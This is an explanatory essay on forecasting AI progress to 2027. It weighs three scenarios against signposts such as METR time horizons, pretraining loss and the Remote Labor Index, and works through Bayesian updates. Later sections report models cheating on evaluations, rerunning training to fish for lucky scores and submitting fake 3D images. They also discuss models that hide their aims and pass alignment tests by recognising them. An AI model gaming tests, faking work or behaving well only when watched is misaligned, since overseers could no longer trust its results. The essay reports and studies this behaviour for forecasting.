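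## A worked set of rival AI scenarios with signposts

A forecaster can avoid getting stuck again every year by writing down, before the results arrive, what each scenario predicts and what would count against it. In December 2026, a forecaster could do this for the period to the end of 2027 with three scenarios, a remainder hypothesis and four existing measurements. The mechanisms and measurements in the example below are real, but the probabilities and thresholds are illustrative.

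### Three mechanisms

In scenario A, AI research speeds itself up because better AI systems do more of the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Progress accelerates if each cycle yields more than went into it. Supporters cite METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. They can also point to Mowshowitz's report that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's Claude models lead its research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

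In scenario B, AI improves quickly wherever a computer can check the answer and slowly elsewhere. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Organisations also take time to change how they work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two results that fit this account. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

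In scenario C, progress slows because the inputs run short. Part of the recent burst came from one-time gains, and further progress depends on chips, electricity, data and money, which can't keep growing so fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same gain arriving a year later, rather than the result of a feedback loop. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that a shortage of computing power isn't yet holding research back, but he still finds it plausible that one will later.

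These scenarios are not yet rivals, because AI could speed up research inside a few companies while most offices hardly change. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for deciding at the end of 2027 which scenario happened, such as answering these questions in order.

1. Did a named index of AI capability rise more slowly in the second half of 2027 than in the second half of 2026? If so, C happened, unless a law or agreement explains the slowdown, in which case the remainder hypothesis was right.
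2. If not, did an outside assessor find a leading company progressing at least three times as fast as in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of AI's own work? If so, A happened.
3. If not, did the best systems still fall short of professional standards in most open-ended work? If so, B happened.
4. If none of these applies, the remainder hypothesis was right.

The second question will be the hardest to settle. METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but that METR had no decisive evidence. The forecaster could name METR as the judge and accept its best estimate, rather than argue in 2028 over what "mainly" means.

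The remainder includes at least two fairly ordinary futures. AI might become good at open-ended work without speeding up its own research much, or a law or an agreement between companies might hold AI back. Listing a few such possibilities makes it easier to estimate how likely an observation would be if A, B and C were all wrong.

### METR's time horizons

METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. With the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis, the curve can be written as

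P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, with horizons of 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 26 minutes at 80 per cent, has a *b* of about 0.83. On this curve it would still complete about 13 per cent of tasks ten times as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

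Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest time horizon would grow from 27 hours in November to roughly 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, by the end of 2027. If AI research sped itself up, so that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, the longest would reach about 580 hours by then.

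Nobody could reliably tell those two numbers apart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, as expected if an error that lengthens every horizon mostly cancels out of the growth rate. The signpost should therefore be a doubling time, such as a METR estimate for 2027 of less than five months.

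A forecaster who expects A might give this an 80 per cent chance. Under B the chance is nearly as high, say 70 per cent, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Under C it might be 15 per cent.

The signpost also has to name a set of tasks. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her January median, but METR had added longer and harder tasks by then, so it is unclear whether the match reflects a good forecast or the change in tasks. Since May, METR had warned in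 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set.

Steady doubling of time horizons may not mean steady progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also barely rises with length among tasks that take weeks, horizons could rise sharply without any acceleration in research.

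### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model to predict text before they teach it to reason or follow instructions. This first stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among.

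*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives this measure for the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

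Under A, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, as AI finds better ways to train AI. Under B, it should fall almost as fast, because a computer can score predictions automatically. Under C, the rate should return towards the old one, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so its March 2026 model may have combined two years of ordinary human research. Later models could then draw on computing power that had sat idle. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". Such a catch-up should end during 2027.

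The signpost could be a fall of at least 0.12 on the same code during 2027, which would have a 75 per cent chance under A, 65 per cent under B and 20 per cent under C. Only OpenAI can measure this, because the code is private, and the company might stop publishing. If it stops, the forecaster has no result and should leave the probabilities unchanged.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend that two indexes of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ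 in how well they use longer output, which might explain the gap.

### The Remote Labor Index

The first two signposts are mainly useful for testing C. Separating A from B requires work that a computer can't grade, such as the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

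The best system passed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This rise fits poorly with B, which predicts slow gains on this kind of work.

Defenders of B can point out that the July figure was partly due to the set-up, in which a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back, and Claude Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project while other models could spend $50. A freelance brief also states what the client wants, which employees often have to find out for themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2,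 although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found the gap was growing. B is a claim about a gap, so comparing the two measures tests it better than watching either alone. If A is right, the gap should shrink as AI takes over research.

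A signpost for the index could be that reviewers accept at least 75 per cent of the projects by the end of 2027, with no more than $150 spent on each. The chances of this might be 75 per cent under A, 40 per cent under B and 15 per cent under C. This signpost would measure only what AI can do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance platform Upwork, looks at what clients ask for. It found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. If AI could do three quarters of freelance projects but clients kept hiring people for them, B would be wrong about ability but right about adoption.

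### An unseen training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closest to the mechanism of scenario A. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

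Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15 per cent when the comparison used similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still didn't match the human method, so models seem to have difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

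Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test. The signpost could resolve yes if, by the end of 2027, some model achieves at least 90 per cent of the gain from a human method in equal training time, where the method was published too late for the model to have seen it. It would resolve no if at least one such test was run on a model released in the second half of 2027 and no model had succeeded. The forecaster also has to make the auxiliary assumption that Epoch AI will choose methods of roughly similar difficulty. This test is narrower than the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, but its result depends on a score rather than on reviewers' taste.

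A yes is likely under Scenario A, with a probability of perhaps 80 per cent. Under B the probability might be 30 per cent, because a computer can score the finished method but can't identify which idea is worth pursuing. It might be 10 per cent under C, and 40 per cent if none of the three scenarios is right.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Who measures it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double in under five months | METR | 80% | 70% | 15% |
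| Loss on OpenAI's code falls by at least 0.12 in a year | OpenAI | 75% | 65% | 20% |
| Reviewers accept 75% of Remote Labor Index projects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| A model matches an unseen training method | Epoch AI | 80% | 30% | 10% |

### An illustrative update

Suppose the forecaster starts with probabilities of 30 per cent for A, 40 for B, 20 for C and 10 for the remainder. The October results have already influenced these numbers, so they can't count again as new evidence. With more than two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in this form:

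P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Here H is one of the four hypotheses and E is the result. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over all four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a yes | Before × chance | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research speeds itself up | 30% | 80% | 24% | 57% | 10% |
| B: checkable tasks race ahead | 40% | 30% | 12% | 29% | 48% |
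| C: inputs run short | 20% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 31% |
| Remainder | 10% | 40% | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The fourth column adds up to 42 per cent, which is the overall chance of a yes. Dividing each of its entries by 42 gives the column for a yes. (The last two columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) After a yes, A is twice as probable as B. After a no, B is nearly five times as probable as A, and C's probability has risen by a larger proportion than B's.

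The forecaster can check the arithmetic by averaging the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For A this gives 0.42 × 57 + 0.58 × 10, which matches the original 30 per cent apart from rounding. Any other result would mean there is a mistake in the table. For the same reason, two people who agree about the chance of a yes can expect to learn something from the answer, but they can't expect it to bring their views closer on average.

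The time horizon signpost separates A from B much less well, with a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or about 1.14. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance under the remainder hypothesis. If the doubling time does stay below five months, A rises from 30 to 40 per cent and B from 40 to 47, while C accounts for nearly all of the corresponding fall. The odds of A against B only rise from 3:4 to 6:7. It would take seven or eight independent results this weak, all favouring A, to equal one success on the unseen training method. Time horizons get far more attention, though, and people who already expect A see each new record as support for it.

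The remainder's probability barely changes in the main example because its 40 per cent chance of a yes is close to the overall 42 per cent. That 40 per cent is the least reliable number in the table. If it were 10 per cent, A would end at 62 per cent after a yes, and if it were 80, A would end at 52. The conclusion holds either way. The remainder's starting probability matters more. Three scenarios that one person has just invented probably deserve less than 90 per cent between them. If the remainder starts at 25 per cent and the others shrink in proportion, A reaches only 48 per cent after a yes.

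Readers can also use their own starting probabilities. A sceptic who gives A 5 per cent, B 60, C 25 and the remainder 10 would raise A to 14 per cent after a yes result and still favour B. The sceptic and the original forecaster would disagree about the future but agree on how strong the test's evidence is.

### Evidence counted twice

Measures of AI progress often share a cause, so a forecaster can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that three sped up around when reasoning models appeared. Treating these as three confirmations of A would count one change in training methods three times. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

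A second test of AI research could cause the same problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Suppose METR repeats the pilot in 2027 and the chance of a further large speed-up is 80 per cent under A and 30 per cent under B, the same as for the unseen method.

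A model that can invent a training method can probably also help people with a script, so the two tests are not independent. Once the first has succeeded, the second might have a 95 per cent chance of success under A and 80 per cent under B, a ratio of only 1.2. If both succeed, the combined ratio is then about 3.2 in favour of A, which raises the odds of A against B from 3 to 4 to 2.4 to 1. Multiplying the original ratios as if the tests were independent would give 7.1 and put the odds above 5 to 1.

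Often nobody knows these conditional chances well enough to use them. It is then simpler to choose one signpost for each cause and ignore the rest. Loss and the Remote Labor Index make a reasonable pair, because developers can improve scores on the Index through reinforcement learning without changing loss.

### Measures that people or models can game

Pachocki proposed loss partly as a safety measure. Companies would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, welcomed the data but objected to relying on loss to set such limits. Kaplan argued that loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

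This matters to forecasters even if no company cheats. Suppose several companies adopt a limit in mid-2027 and move their effort from the first stage of training to the second. Loss would stop falling and scenario C would seem to be coming true, even though the models kept improving. Once regulators or companies start using a signpost as a limit, the likelihood ratio that the forecaster gave it no longer holds.

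Models also game tests on their own. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports that excluding the affected runs gave a time horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of its figures robust. In InnovationEval, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that one might score well by luck. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

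One remedy is to have people inspect the work, which is expensive but hard to replace. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the Remote Labor Index, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model and looking at its shape. A forecaster can also name in advance who will decide whether a result came from cheating, because otherwise supporters of A will accept 71 hours and supporters of C will accept 13.

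### Reactions that change the outcome

Governments and companies read the same measurements as forecasters and may act on them. A success on the unseen training method might persuade a government to restrict AI research, so strong evidence for A could end up preventing A. Under the questions above, a slowdown explained by a law or agreement counts towards the remainder, not C. Someone who considers such a law fairly likely should give the remainder more than 10 per cent.

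A reaction can also spoil a measurement without changing the scenario. American export controls interrupted the July test of Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. This made little difference to the result, since the model would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the remaining 22. Anthropic has also deliberately limited one model's ability to do AI research, which kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing it.

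Suppose that under both A and B there is a one in four chance that companies limit all their public models in this way, making the answer to Epoch AI's question no. The chance of a yes falls from 80 to 60 per cent under A and from 30 to 22.5 per cent under B. A no then favours B over A by less than 2 to 1, down from 3.5 to 1, because it may mean only that companies' limits kept the best models from being tried.

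The forecaster can avoid much of this by making the signpost conditional. For example, the forecast "If Epoch AI can test an unrestricted model, that model will match the human method" counts as neither right nor wrong if Epoch AI can't test one. But conditions also make it easier to excuse a bad forecast, so they have to be few, and someone other than the forecaster should be able to check them.

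### Scenarios that look the same until late

In one version of Scenario A, AI systems have the aims their developers intended, and in another they have different aims and hide them until nobody can stop them. The second version also predicts good behaviour, because a system that wanted to avoid correction would behave well whenever it thought someone was checking. The two versions make the same predictions about time horizons, loss, freelance work and new training methods, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every signpost in the table.

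Tests of a model's aims should distinguish between the rival scenarios, but only if the model can't recognise a test. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

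Suppose a model with the intended aims passes an alignment test 95 per cent of the time. If a model with hidden aims couldn't recognise the test, it might pass 40 per cent of the time, and a pass would favour the hypothesis that the model has the intended aims by about 2.4 to 1. If it could usually recognise the test, it might pass 90 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be less than 1.1 to 1. Ten passes wouldn't be much better evidence than one, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

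Such a scenario should stay on the list even though it has no early signs, because a hypothesis can make the same predictions as its rival for years and still be true, as Yudkowsky points out about sudden takeoff. It is better to write "no signpost expected" beside it and leave its probability unchanged. A year without a stall is evidence against a stall, but a year of good behaviour gives hardly any reason to lower the probability of hidden aims if the models could recognise the tests.

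Researchers can still measure how well models tell a test from real work. If models get better at it, even a long run of passes should reassure people less. A pass becomes better evidence if models get worse at it or researchers build more realistic tests. Until then, anyone deciding on precautions has to rely mainly on how likely they initially thought the scenario was and how bad it would be.

### A checklist for authors

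1. Describe each scenario's mechanism in words that its supporters would accept, and ask one of them.
2. Write a rule that will pick exactly one scenario on a stated date.
3. Give the remainder hypothesis its own probability, and list a few things it might contain.
4. For every signpost, name the measurer, the version of the test, the threshold and the deadline. Say when there is no result.
5. Write down the chance of each result under every hypothesis before anyone knows the answer.
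6. Drop signposts with nearly equal chances under the scenarios you want to separate, however famous they are.
7. Where two signposts share a cause, use one, or estimate the second given the first.
8. Decide who rules on cheating and on restrictions that spoil a test.
9. Mark the scenarios that have no early signpost, and don't lower their probability just because nothing has happened.
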